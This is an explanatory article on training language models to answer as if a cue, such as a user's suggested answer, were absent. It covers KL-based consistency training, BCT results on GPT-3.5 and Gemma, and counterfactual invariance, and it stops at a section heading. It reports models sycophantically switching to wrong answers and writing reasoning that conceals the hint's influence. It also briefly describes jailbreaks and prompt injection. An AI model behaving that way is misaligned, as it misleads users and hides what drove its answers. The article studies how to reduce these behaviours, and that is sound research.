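# Training models to respond as if a specific cue were absent

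## What it means to train a model to answer as if a cue were absent

Several training methods try to stop one element of a language model's input from influencing its output. In each, the developer finds out how the model responds without that element, then trains it to respond the same way when the element is present. Much of this work, including the simplest case, concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts.

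A model correctly answers A to a multiple-choice question. In a new conversation, the user asks the same question and adds "I think it is B" without giving a reason, and the model answers B. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) took questions that a model answered correctly without a hint, added a hint toward one wrong option, and measured how often the model switched to that option. Models tuned as assistants switched on 4% to 98% of these questions, depending on the model and the kind of hint.

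A hint can change the model's reasoning along with its answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answers a question about oil spills. Without a hint, the model reasons that spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supports option A. When the user hints at B, it reasons that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients. It does not mention the hint, so someone who read only the explanation could not tell that the user's guess had influenced it.

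The cue is the element of a prompt whose influence the developer wants to remove. The prompt that contains it is called the cued prompt ("wrapped", "biased" or "attacked" in some papers), and the same prompt without it is called the cue-free prompt ("clean" in many papers).

### Fine-tuning and KL divergence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To write a response, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. When a question calls for a single letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D at that one position describe the answer almost completely. (Almost, because a model may open with something other than a letter.)

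Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A loss function measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the desired output. The training algorithm shrinks this gap in small steps by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the desired output is a fixed text, and the loss is low when the model gives each token of that text a high probability.

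Sometimes the desired output is a whole set of probabilities. The loss then has to compare two distributions, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a target distribution P and a model's distribution Q over the same options, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

The sum is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Because P weights each term, KL(P ‖ Q) grows mainly where P is large and Q is small, so swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

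### The pattern in three steps

1. Form the cue-free prompt. Developers often work in the other direction, starting from an ordinary question and inserting a cue, so that the cue-free version exists from the start.
2. Run the frozen model, a copy of the model fixed before training, on the cue-free prompt and record its response. This response is the cue-free target.
3. Train the model to give that response to the cued prompt.

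In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind train a model "to react as if that cue were not present", as Irpan and colleagues put it in a post about the paper. They call this consistency training, a name that also covers training a model to behave the same on other kinds of related inputs.

Written as a loss, the general objective is to minimise

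E[ KL( p_frozen(· | cue-free prompt) ‖ p_trained(· | cued prompt) ) ]

where E is the average over all pairs of prompts in the training set. Only the right-hand distribution can move. This matters, because if both sides could move, the model could reach zero loss by answering A to everything, which is perfectly consistent and useless. At the start of training the two models are identical, so any divergence between them comes from the cue alone.

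Most responses are longer than one letter. For those, the loss compares the two distributions at every position and averages the results. *Instruct, Not Answer* gives the loss in this form for a related method, and adapted to cues it reads

(1/T) · Σ KL( p_frozen(· | cue-free prompt, y so far) ‖ p_trained(· | cued prompt, y so far) )

for a response y of T tokens that the frozen model wrote.

A developer can pursue this objective without the full probabilities by sampling answers from the frozen model and fine-tuning on them as plain text, as bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) does. This method has the same minimum because, averaged over many samples, the loss on the text equals the KL divergence plus a constant that training cannot change.

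Some newer methods reverse the KL divergence. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) have the model being trained answer the cued prompt. The frozen model then scores each token of that answer, given the cue-free prompt. This minimises KL(p_trained ‖ p_frozen), which, like the original divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. The two directions differ when the model cannot match the target exactly. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain that the original direction pushes a model to give some probability to everything in the target, while the reversed one concentrates probability on the responses the target makes likely. The reversed form also trains the model on text it writes, including its mistakes.

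### A worked example

Suppose that A is correct and that the probabilities of the four letters sum to 1. The second column shows the frozen model's probabilities on the cue-free prompt. The third column shows the untrained model's probabilities when the prompt includes "I think it is B".

| Option | Cue-free target | Cued prompt, before training | Term in the KL sum | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
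| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.593 | up 0.40 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.60 | −0.208 | down 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.06 | +0.051 | up 0.04 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.011 | up 0.01 |

The terms add up to a divergence of about 0.447 nats. Nearly all of the positive part comes from A, the option that the cue made less likely.

Training raises A, C and D and lowers B. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each token, and the gradient of this loss with respect to each score is the current probability minus the target. A step downhill therefore changes the scores in proportion to the last column. If one step moved the scores by exactly those amounts, the new probabilities would be about 0.48, 0.41, 0.07 and 0.04. A would already be back in front, and the divergence would have fallen to about 0.16 nats. (Real training moves weights that many prompts share, so its path is less tidy.)

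Training lowers the probability of B to 0.15, not to zero. The aim is to restore the model's original uncertainty, and it gave B a probability of 0.15 before the user's cue. In the reverse direction, the divergence starts at about 0.538 nats, and B contributes the largest term because each option is weighted by its current probability under the model.

### Why not delete the cue, or train on the right answer?

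The obvious remedy for a harmful cue is to remove it from the prompt before the model answers. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had the model rewrite the prompt without the user's opinion, then answer the rewritten version. They tested Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat on 200 trivia prompts with opinions added. Accuracy was 62.8% on the prompts as given, 80.3% after rewriting, and 82.0% on the same questions with no opinion in them. For plain opinions on trivia, removing the cue recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

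Rewriting the prompt, however, requires an extra pass through the model for every request, and if the rewrite drops something that mattered, the model has to answer without it. The larger difficulty is finding the cue in each new prompt. For prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that an AI system reads, finding the cue is most of the problem. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can't give a model the input without the injection at run time, but can easily do so in training, because they inserted the injection and know where it is. They use that knowledge only during training, and the trained model then has to handle prompts with the cue still in them.

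The other obvious remedy is to train on correct answers. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on synthetic examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion. This reduced sycophancy, but it requires claims labeled as true or false. It also worked best after they removed the claims that the model could not already label correctly.

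A cue-free target needs no such labels. In the example, the loss doesn't depend on A being correct. A label would set the target to 1 for A and 0 for the rest, so training would lower the probabilities of C and D as well as B and make the model more certain than it was. The cue-free target is just the earlier distribution, so the method can also be used for open-ended requests that have no reference answer. Irpan and colleagues add that fixed sets of answers become outdated, either because the developer's guidelines change or because an older and weaker model wrote them. Their experiments supported the concern about weaker models for sycophancy, but not consistently for jailbreaks, which are prompts that use role-play or other framing to get a harmful request past a model's refusals.

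Because the method uses no labels, it can teach only what the cue-free response already contains. If C were the correct option in the example, training would still move the model toward A. Irpan and colleagues say that the training strengthens existing good behaviour and does not add new kinds. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly. Without such a filter, the method copies bad responses just as it copies good ones. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that models that were already sycophantic became more so.

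### Where the idea comes from

The older precursor is consistency regularisation, which learns from unlabelled data. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to make the same prediction on an unlabelled example and an altered version of it. One way to alter text was to translate it into another language and back, which yields a paraphrase. A fixed copy of the model's current weights supplied the target prediction, and training on a small labelled set at the same time anchored the predictions. On a film-review task, the method reached an error rate of 4.20% with 20 labelled reviews, slightly better than the best earlier model, which had used 25,000.

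Xie and colleagues required that an alteration leave the right answer unchanged. A user's guess meets that condition, since saying "I think it is B" does not make B true, but the guess may still be evidence. If users who offer a guess are right more often than the model, ignoring them lowers accuracy, a problem that never arises with a paraphrase. Even in Weston and Sukhbaatar's trivia test, when the user suggested the correct answer, the ordinary model did better with the opinion than without it.

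The more closely related method is context distillation, which trains a model to act as if an absent context were present. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced it so that a model would not have to process a long prompt of fourteen example conversations before every exchange. The loss was KL(p_0(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)), where C is the context, X is other text, p_0 is the initial model and p_θ is the model being trained. If C is instead a cue, moving it from p_0's input to p_θ's gives the objective for training a model to answer as if the cue were absent.

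They also explain why fine-tuning on the context itself would not have the same effect. A model shown the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. If it is instead fine-tuned on that list, it learns that such lists are common, but it does not start the next text by predicting 64. To reproduce the behaviour that a context produces, the model has to be trained on its responses to that context. Likewise, to reproduce the behaviour that a cue's absence produces, it has to be trained on its responses when the cue is absent.

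Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) developed the method further in *Learning by Distilling Context*. Their teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in what they read. On ten language tasks, a teacher with full instructions scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student, which saw no instructions, scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after, so distillation closed about three quarters of the gap. Snell and colleagues describe the teacher's score as generally an upper bound on the student's, but some of the students that Ye and colleagues trained did better than the same model with the context in its prompt.

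Han and colleagues treat the two directions as one procedure. They call it invariance when the student's input contains something extra that the student should ignore, and compression when the teacher's input contains something extra that the student should learn.

### Uses, and what can go wrong

Besides sycophancy and jailbreaks, this kind of training is also used against prompt injection and demographic bias. For prompt injection, the target is the answer the model would give to the user's request without the planted instruction. For demographic bias, the cue may be a name that signals a group. In unlearning, the model should behave as if certain training data were absent, and the ideal reference is a model trained from scratch without that data.

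In each use, the training works if the cued response comes close to the target on prompts the model has not seen. A low loss on the training pairs does not establish this. The cue may also leak, meaning that it or something correlated with it still affects the output. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two models with four such methods, always placing the cue at the front of the prompt. Training removed much of the cue's effect in that position, but usually far less when the cue came after the answer options.

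Optimisation cannot determine whether the developer chose the right thing to leave out, because the loss is lowest when the model ignores the cue completely. If a user's remark is partly noise and partly information, a target that leaves out the whole remark trains the model to ignore the information too. In the same experiments, hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one, so the models had not learned to resist misleading cues while still using good ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar side effect from a different intervention, which reduced deference to users but also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

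## Choosing the input in which the cue is absent

If a developer inserted the cue into an ordinary question, the cue-free prompt is the original question. But many cues come in prompts that someone else wrote, and some, such as a patient's sex, always have one value or another. The developer then has to decide what "absent" should mean, and that choice changes the training target.

### Four versions of one prompt

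The cue is the second sentence of the prompt "Botanically, is a tomato a fruit or a vegetable? I think it is a vegetable." The table shows four ways to remove the cue's influence, with invented probabilities that a frozen model might give to the correct answer, "fruit".

| Method | What follows the question | Probability of "fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| None (cued prompt) | I think it is a vegetable. | 0.50 |
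| Deletion | (nothing) | 0.90 |
| Replacement | I have not made up my mind. | 0.84 |
| Swapping | I think it is a fruit. | 0.98 |
| Averaging | each opinion in turn, weighted equally | 0.74 |

The last figure is the mean of 0.50 and 0.98. All four methods move the model towards "fruit", but by quite different amounts.

Replacing the cue with something neutral depends on what counts as neutral. In an example from *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), a user says that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea and asks not to be given fake reassurance. In the neutral version, the user says that people were quiet after the idea and asks how to interpret that. This removes the confident claim, but it also adds the silence and drops the request about reassurance, so the claim may not be the reason the answer changes. A narrower replacement changes only who holds the opinion. *BASIL* (2025),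 a framework for measuring sycophancy, compares a user's prediction with the same prediction from an unnamed third party. A training target built from the third-party prompt would remove the influence of the user's identity but keep the influence of the claim.

Swapping is useful for measurement because it needs no neutral version. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) nudged six models towards an answer and then away from it, with the same degree of certainty each time. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often a model gives the answer under the two nudges, so a model that ignores the direction of the nudge scores zero. Most scores were positive. A model can score zero and still be influenced if both nudges push it the same way, for instance by making it more cautious whenever a user has a view.

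A swapped prompt works badly as a fixed target. In the tomato example, it would train the model to answer "fruit" with probability 0.98 when the user says "vegetable", and with probability 0.50 when the user says "fruit". The model would then contradict its users. Swapped pairs therefore suit a loss that pulls the two responses towards each other. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way for race and gender.

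A definition from research on explaining models accounts for the difference. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues 26 methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input. It requires that the output after a removal not depend on what the removed part was. Deletion meets this requirement, as do substituting a fixed replacement and averaging over all possible values, including the original. Swapping fails because anyone who knows the rule can work out the original opinion from the new one. Averaging over every value except the original fails for the same reason.

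### Why deletion can mislead

Deleting the cue may not make a prompt neutral, because the model may assume a value for the missing information. If a medical question does not mention the patient's sex, for example, the model may assume one. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), which discusses people who seek legal help from AI without a lawyer, cites a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues on prompts that omitted necessary information. Models assumed a value without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time. If a model assumes a male patient whenever the prompt doesn't specify, training it to give that answer to prompts about women would make it treat women as men rather than remove the influence of sex.

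The remaining text may also be unlike anything the model normally reads. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly detected a brain tumour, but switched to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. The mask itself had pushed the prediction towards that class. In their tests on medical questions, they masked words by replacing each one with a dummy string.

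How a cue is removed matters for language models. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) points out that a mask token, unlike plain deletion, indicates to the model that text is hidden. Models are poor at noticing plain deletions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), they received a document and a shortened copy and had to list what was missing, and explicit markers at the gaps improved their performance by 35.7% on average. This favours deletion over a placeholder when the cue is a whole sentence, such as the user's opinion, because many people ask questions without giving an opinion and the shortened prompt looks ordinary. The case for deletion is weaker when the cue is a single word. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), prompts with important words erased or masked were often outside the usual range of inputs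 for an instruction-tuned Gemma model, while prompts in which another model had rewritten those words stayed within it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of replacing a value inside a model: deletion, which removes information about the input, and "spoofing", which inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different or unfamiliar one. They measured both in GPT-2, a small early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should end with "John". Setting a component's output to zero removes all its information about the sentence, and so does setting it to a constant chosen to do the least damage. For the median component, the chosen constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero, so the rest of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. They studied internal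 components and not prompts, but a badly chosen placeholder could plausibly distort a cue-free target in the same way.

Other parts of the prompt may depend on the cue too. If the user writes "I think it is a vegetable, and my sister agrees. Are we right?", deleting the first clause leaves a question that makes no sense. In a longer conversation, the model's earlier replies may reflect the user's opinion, and deleting the opinion does not change those replies.

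Every edit changes the wording as well as the cue. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026, a different team from the 2025 one) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, the figure was 14.1%, a difference well within chance. A developer who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model was biased and train against noise. The same comparison did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so rewording does not account for every effect. These results suggest building the training target from several wordings of the cue-free prompt, which should average out some of the effects of phrasing.

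### Intervening on a cue and conditioning on its absence

Researchers can intervene on a cue by changing it and holding the rest of the prompt fixed, or condition on its absence by looking only at prompts that already lack it. In the notation of causal inference, these give P(answer | do(no cue)) and P(answer | no cue), which can differ a great deal.

Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and that without an opinion in the prompt, a model correctly answers 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Users state an opinion on 80% of the easy questions but only 20% of the hard ones. Four fifths of the prompts without an opinion are therefore hard, and the model's accuracy on them is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%. If the developer deletes the opinion from every prompt that has one, accuracy over all questions is 70%. The 12-point gap comes entirely from which questions people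 ask without an opinion. A cue-free target should come from deleting the cue, because the aim is to answer the same question without it.

Deleting the opinion does not solve the problem of silence, however. The developer knows about the deletion, but the model receives only the edited prompt and interprets it as it would any other prompt without an opinion. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) analyses a related mismatch, in which a model treats its own outputs as evidence about hidden facts. Those outputs are interventions and carry no such evidence, so the model draws false inferences from them.

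The distinction also affects averaging, where the developer has to choose weights for the alternatives. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the choice with a function that returns its first input and ignores its second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and they are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Suppose the second input is 1 and the first is missing. Conditioning on the second fills in a 1 for the first, so the output is 1. Drawing the first from its overall distribution gives an average output of 1/2, the same as when neither input is known. Conditioning therefore credits the second input with an effect it does not have.

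They conclude that the overall distribution is the right one for dropped inputs. Covert and colleagues favour conditioning because they consider it the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Conditioning measures how much information the inputs carry, while the overall distribution shows what the function does with them.

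Conditioning on the question can bring a common misconception back into a cue-free target. Suppose that 90% of users who give an opinion on tomatoes say "vegetable". Weighting the two opinions by their frequency for this question gives a target of 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.98 ≈ 0.55 for "fruit", hardly better than the 0.50 from the cued prompt. Equal weights avoid this, but their target of 0.74 is still well below the 0.90 from deletion, because the wrong opinion lowers the frozen model's probability of "fruit" so much. Averaging makes more sense for an attribute that always has some value, where deletion would only lead the model to guess it.

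### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give a formal definition of what it means for a prediction not to depend on something. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z, with everything else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

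f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The definition, which allows exceptions with probability zero, covers everything that Z influences, not only the words that express it. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews, the counterfactual version of an enthusiastic review is both shorter and less enthusiastic. An edit that changes only the adjectives therefore tests less than the definition requires.

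Nobody observes the same naturally written text both with and without the cue. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. The patterns depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

In their first case, the text causes the label. Readers see a product review and vote on whether it is helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Sentiment and votes may be correlated because of a common cause, such as the type of product. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that sentiment does not affect, and under their assumptions that part is independent of sentiment. The predictions must therefore be independent of Z:

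f(X) ⊥ Z

In the second case, the label causes the text. A reviewer has decided how many stars a film deserves and writes a review to explain the rating, and Z is the genre. Suppose that 70% of the comedies in the data have high ratings, against 30% of the horror films. A perfect predictor that never uses genre will still predict a high rating for 70% of the comedies and 30% of the horror films, so its predictions are correlated with genre. The correlation disappears among films with the same rating. The condition here is independence given the label:

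f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

This conditional version can also apply when the text causes the label, if the correlation comes from how someone selected the data and some further assumptions hold.

Enforcing the wrong condition does harm. In the film example, requiring equal predictions for both genres would cause a sound predictor to make errors. Veitch and colleagues tested this by predicting the star ratings of clothing reviews from their text, after altering the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal. With a penalty that matched the causal direction, changing the signal flipped 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the mismatched penalty was 2.8%, and that penalty could achieve invariance only with a large loss of accuracy. They also swapped positive and negative adjectives in reviews without the added signal, and the mismatched penalty made one set of models more sensitive to the swap.

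Both conditions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy them and still use Z. Training on pairs of prompts with and without a cue avoids this problem by comparing the two versions directly, but it only works for cues that the developer knows how to edit. Some cues, such as signs that a prompt is part of a test, have no obvious cue-free version. Veitch and colleagues' definition carries over to question answering, where much of the work on sycophancy takes place, more easily than their theorems do. They say that it isn't obvious how to extend their results to that setting.

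### What it costs to ignore a cue

Invariance says nothing about whether the cue was useful. Let Y be the right answer, C the cue and X the rest of the prompt. Log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, is −ln of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. For a model q that sees only X, the expected loss is

E[−ln q(Y|X)] = H(Y|X) + E[ KL( p(·|X) ‖ q(·|X) ) ]

where p is the true distribution and H(Y|X) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The KL term falls to zero when q equals p, so the best achievable loss is H(Y|X). By the same argument, the best achievable loss for a model that also sees the cue is H(Y|X,C). The cost of ignoring the cue is the difference:

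H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C) = E[ KL( p(·|X,C) ‖ p(·|X) ) ] = I(Y;C|X)

The last expression is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the cue. It is zero only if p(Y|X,C) = p(Y|X), meaning that the cue adds no information about the answer beyond what is in the rest of the prompt. Otherwise, even a perfectly trained model predicts the answer less well when it ignores the cue.

Suppose a question has two equally likely options. The model's own evidence points to the right one 60% of the time, and the user's suggestion is independently right 70% of the time. A model that ignores the suggestion is right 60% of the time.

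The two sources agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of questions, and when they agree they are right 78% of the time. On the other 46%, the user is right in 28 cases out of 46 and the model in 18, so the best policy is to side with the user. Total accuracy is then 42% + 28% = 70%, the same as the user's accuracy alone. The model's evidence still helps the model judge how confident to be, which is 78% when the two agree and 61% when they disagree.

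| User's accuracy | Accuracy if ignored | Best accuracy with both | Cost in log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 70% | 0.079 |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| 55% | 60% | 60% | 0.005 |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 0.079 |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 0.355 |

If the user's suggestion is right 50% of the time, it gives no information, and the model loses nothing by ignoring it. If the suggestion is right 55% of the time, it is never strong enough to overrule the model's own evidence, so ignoring it does not change accuracy, but the model could have used it to adjust its confidence. A user who is right only 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the model can choose the opposite option. The hints in a test where every hint is wrong are therefore informative too.

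These losses are relative to a model that makes the best use of the cue, which real models often don't. A model that always follows a user with 55% accuracy would improve by ignoring them. But models can weigh sources to some extent. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that models adopted a source's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Willingness to yield also seems to be partly a general trait. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Training a model to ignore claims in general would therefore lose some of the benefit of weighing sources.

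### Reasons to ignore an informative cue

The average accuracy of 70% applies to users who are trying to be right, but an attacker who controls the cue can make it wrong at will. The best policy in the example sides with the user in every disagreement, so an attacker who always names the wrong option would reduce its accuracy from 70% to zero, while a model that ignores the suggestion would stay at 60%. If attackers write a share *a* of the prompts, siding with the user is right 0.7 × (1 − *a*) of the time, which is below 60% once attackers write more than one prompt in seven. A much smaller share would justify ignoring the cue when a wrong answer can do serious damage, as when a planted instruction makes an AI system send out private files.

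The relationship between cue and answer may also change without an attacker. In the review experiments of Veitch and colleagues, ordinary classifiers learned to use a correlation between sentiment and the label, and their accuracy fell sharply when that correlation was reversed, to below chance in the case of helpfulness votes. The invariant predictors were somewhat less accurate on the original data but held up better on the shifted data. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor has the best worst-case performance over all such shifts under certain conditions, mainly that the attribute provides no information about the label except through the unstable correlation. If some of the attribute's information would be useful everywhere, an invariant predictor discards that too.

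Using a cue may also be unfair, even if it predicts well. An applicant's ethnicity might correlate with loan repayment in some data set, but a lender should still not base a decision on it. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision be the same had the person belonged to another group, which is counterfactual invariance applied to such attributes. The same attribute can be legitimate to use in other decisions, as a patient's sex is in many diagnoses. Demir and colleagues therefore worked with domain experts on a policy for labelling each pair of prompts by whether the demographic detail affects what a correct response requires. They trained for invariance only on the pairs where it does not.

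## Training on the model's own cue-free answers

A developer can take the model's own answer to a prompt without an irrelevant cue and use it as the training target for the same prompt with the cue. In 2024, Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which does this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. BCT requires no access to the model's weights or activations, so they could run it on GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

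### How BCT works

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question, ask it to think step by step, and sample a response containing both reasoning and an answer.
2. Insert a suggestion into the question, such as "I think the answer is B", choosing the option at random.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the response from step 1 to the prompt from step 2.
4. Mix in general instruction data, so that the model does not learn to disregard what users ask for.

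Chua and colleagues used 10,000 cued examples, half with reasoning and half with only an answer, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses to the instructions too, so none of the targets came from people or from a stronger model. They varied the cue, using 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, a negated form ("I don't think the answer is B") and several positions in the prompt. Training on the full set of variations reduced the influence of other kinds of cue by 37% on average, compared with 20% for a single wording.

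*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* uses the name BCT for a version that matches the model's full probabilities instead of sampled text.

### Why the suggested option is random

Chua and colleagues wanted the model's answers to be uncorrelated with the user's suggestion, not opposed to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered 91% of the questions from ARC Easy, one of the training sets. If each question has four options, a random suggestion matches the target answer a quarter of the time, as any other option would, so fine-tuning doesn't reward the model for moving towards or away from it. A suggestion that was always wrong would match the target only when the model had made that particular mistake, which is about 3% of the time if its mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Fine-tuning would then reward the model for treating whatever the user suggests as less likely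 to be correct.

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. The method adds claims about what most people believe, which support the right answer half the time. The reward depends on correct labels, so this is not training on cue-free targets, but it shows that the idea also works with reinforcement learning. On questions with misleading claims, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 70.1% to 83.3%.

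A random suggestion gives the model no incentive to oppose the user or to follow the suggestion, and Gupta and colleagues found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

### Results on nine cues

Chua and colleagues measured a cue's influence by pointing it at a wrong option. Their metric, the biased reasoning rate, is how often the model chose that option with the cue minus how often it chose it without the cue.

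Further fine-tuning on a model's own answers may change how it reacts to cues even if the training data contain no cues, so the experiment also included a control model. It was trained on the same amount of text, but with cue-free prompts paired with cue-free answers. The table gives each model's biased reasoning rate in percent. For "Are you sure?" and for the order of responses, it gives the share of answers that changed.

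| Cue | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| The model's earlier turn contains a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| A worked example has the wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares mark the right answers in the examples, then a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
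| Bets in the examples turn out as the odds favoured, but the final bet does not | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| The prompt contains an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Two responses to compare appear in a different order | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the influence of the user's suggestion by 86% on question sets that were not in the training data. For the other eight cues, it reduced the average influence by 37% (16 points), compared with 12% (5 points) for the control. The control was trained without any cues, so pairing cued prompts with cue-free answers does not explain all of BCT's 16-point reduction.

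BCT had the smallest proportional effect on the biases caused by an argument for a wrong answer and by the order of the responses. Chua and colleagues suggest that an argument leads the model to copy flawed steps from the prompt, whereas other cues may simply anchor it on an option. They point out that the order of the responses adds no text to the prompt that the model could learn to ignore. BCT also could not have trained on this cue directly, because two responses always come in some order, so no cue-free prompt exists. The training did not make the model more consistent in general. When the researchers paraphrased questions, answers from both the BCT model and the control model varied slightly more than those from GPT-3.5.

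The reasoning in the targets contributed to the result, but training almost entirely on bare answers still reduced the influence of the eight other cues by 30%, even when the model reasoned step by step in the test. With reasoning in the targets, the model also produced fewer persuasive wrong explanations, which are the cases a human reviewer is least likely to catch. Chua and colleagues read responses to MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, without knowing which model had written them. The share of responses in which the model followed the cue and gave a coherent argument for its answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

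The training did little harm to general performance. Accuracy on cue-free questions was 61.5%, compared with 61.1% for the control and 62.9% for the original model, and scores on a general test of instruction-following did not drop. But accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to follow the user's text by repeating the user's mistakes.

### BCT on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues applied BCT to four of Google's open-weight Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a frontier model in 2025, with its reasoning turned off. (They also introduced ACT, which matches internal activations instead of answers.) They compared BCT with two alternatives that used the same kind of cued prompt.

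One alternative was fine-tuning on "stale" targets, meaning answers from an older model. For sycophancy, these were the GPT-3.5 answers from the original BCT study. The other was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each training pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The preferred response was the model's answer to the cue-free prompt, and the rejected one was its answer to the cued prompt.

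The first number in each cell is the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model did not choose the wrong answer the user suggested. The second is its accuracy on the same questions without a suggestion.

| Model | Before | BCT | Stale targets | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 |
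| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 |

On the Gemma models, BCT improved resistance to the suggestion by 10 to 13 points without lowering accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, gained 3 points in resistance and lost about 1 point of accuracy.

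These figures are not comparable with the 86% reduction on GPT-3.5. A model that answers 61% of questions correctly will sometimes pick the suggested wrong answer by mistake. This measure counts those mistakes as sycophancy, while the biased reasoning rate subtracts them. The designs also differ, because Irpan and colleagues always had the user prefer a wrong answer, in both training and testing. So a model that had learned to avoid the user's choice would score as well as one that had learned to ignore it.

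### What the preference-learning variant changes

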